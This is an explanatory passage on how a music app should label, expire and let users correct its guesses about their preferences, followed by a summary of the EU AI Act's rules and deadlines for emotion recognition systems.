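Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each item as something the user stated, something inferred from identified evidence, or something generated without evidence. The label matters most when one guess leads to another. Suppose people who like the song have a 70% chance of liking the singer's album, and other people have a 20% chance. If there is a 34% chance that the listener likes the song, there is a 37% chance that they like the album. If the app has stored its guess about the song as a fact, it will calculate 70% instead. Linking the two guesses also lets the app withdraw the second when the first turns out to be wrong.

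An app's guesses about a user's preferences should expire because tastes change. If the app is 90% sure of a preference and 5% of such preferences lapse each month, the probability falls below 80% in the third month. The app should then ask again or stop using the guess for decisions that require at least 80% confidence. Preferences the user has stated can also go out of date, but the app should usually keep them longer.

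The participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct wrong inferences and to restrict who could use some of the correct ones. A correction has to take priority over the signals that led to the mistake, or the app will restore the deleted entry the next time the user smiles. The app should therefore record that the user rejected the inference. It should also store the situation with the preference, so that it doesn't play loud music at bedtime because the user likes it while cooking.

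### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or heartbeats. The wording of a chat message isn't biometric data, so software that infers a mood only from what somebody writes falls outside the definition.

Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition technology, because the expression of emotion varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The evidence on faces supports all three. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties by itself.

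The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes emotion recognition wherever the Act doesn't ban it. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
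| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The website Agent Liability EU gives the date for the Act's prohibitions. The law firm Goodwin confirms in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the transparency duties are now in force and cover products that score emotions, including those that don't count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL give the new date for high-risk systems.

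Whether the ban applies depends on the setting, not the system's accuracy. The preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, which greater accuracy would not change. At home, the kitchen app is legal if it tells the listener that it is reading her emotions, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the high-risk duties. If a restaurant installed the same app to choose music based on its cooks' smiles, the ban would already apply.
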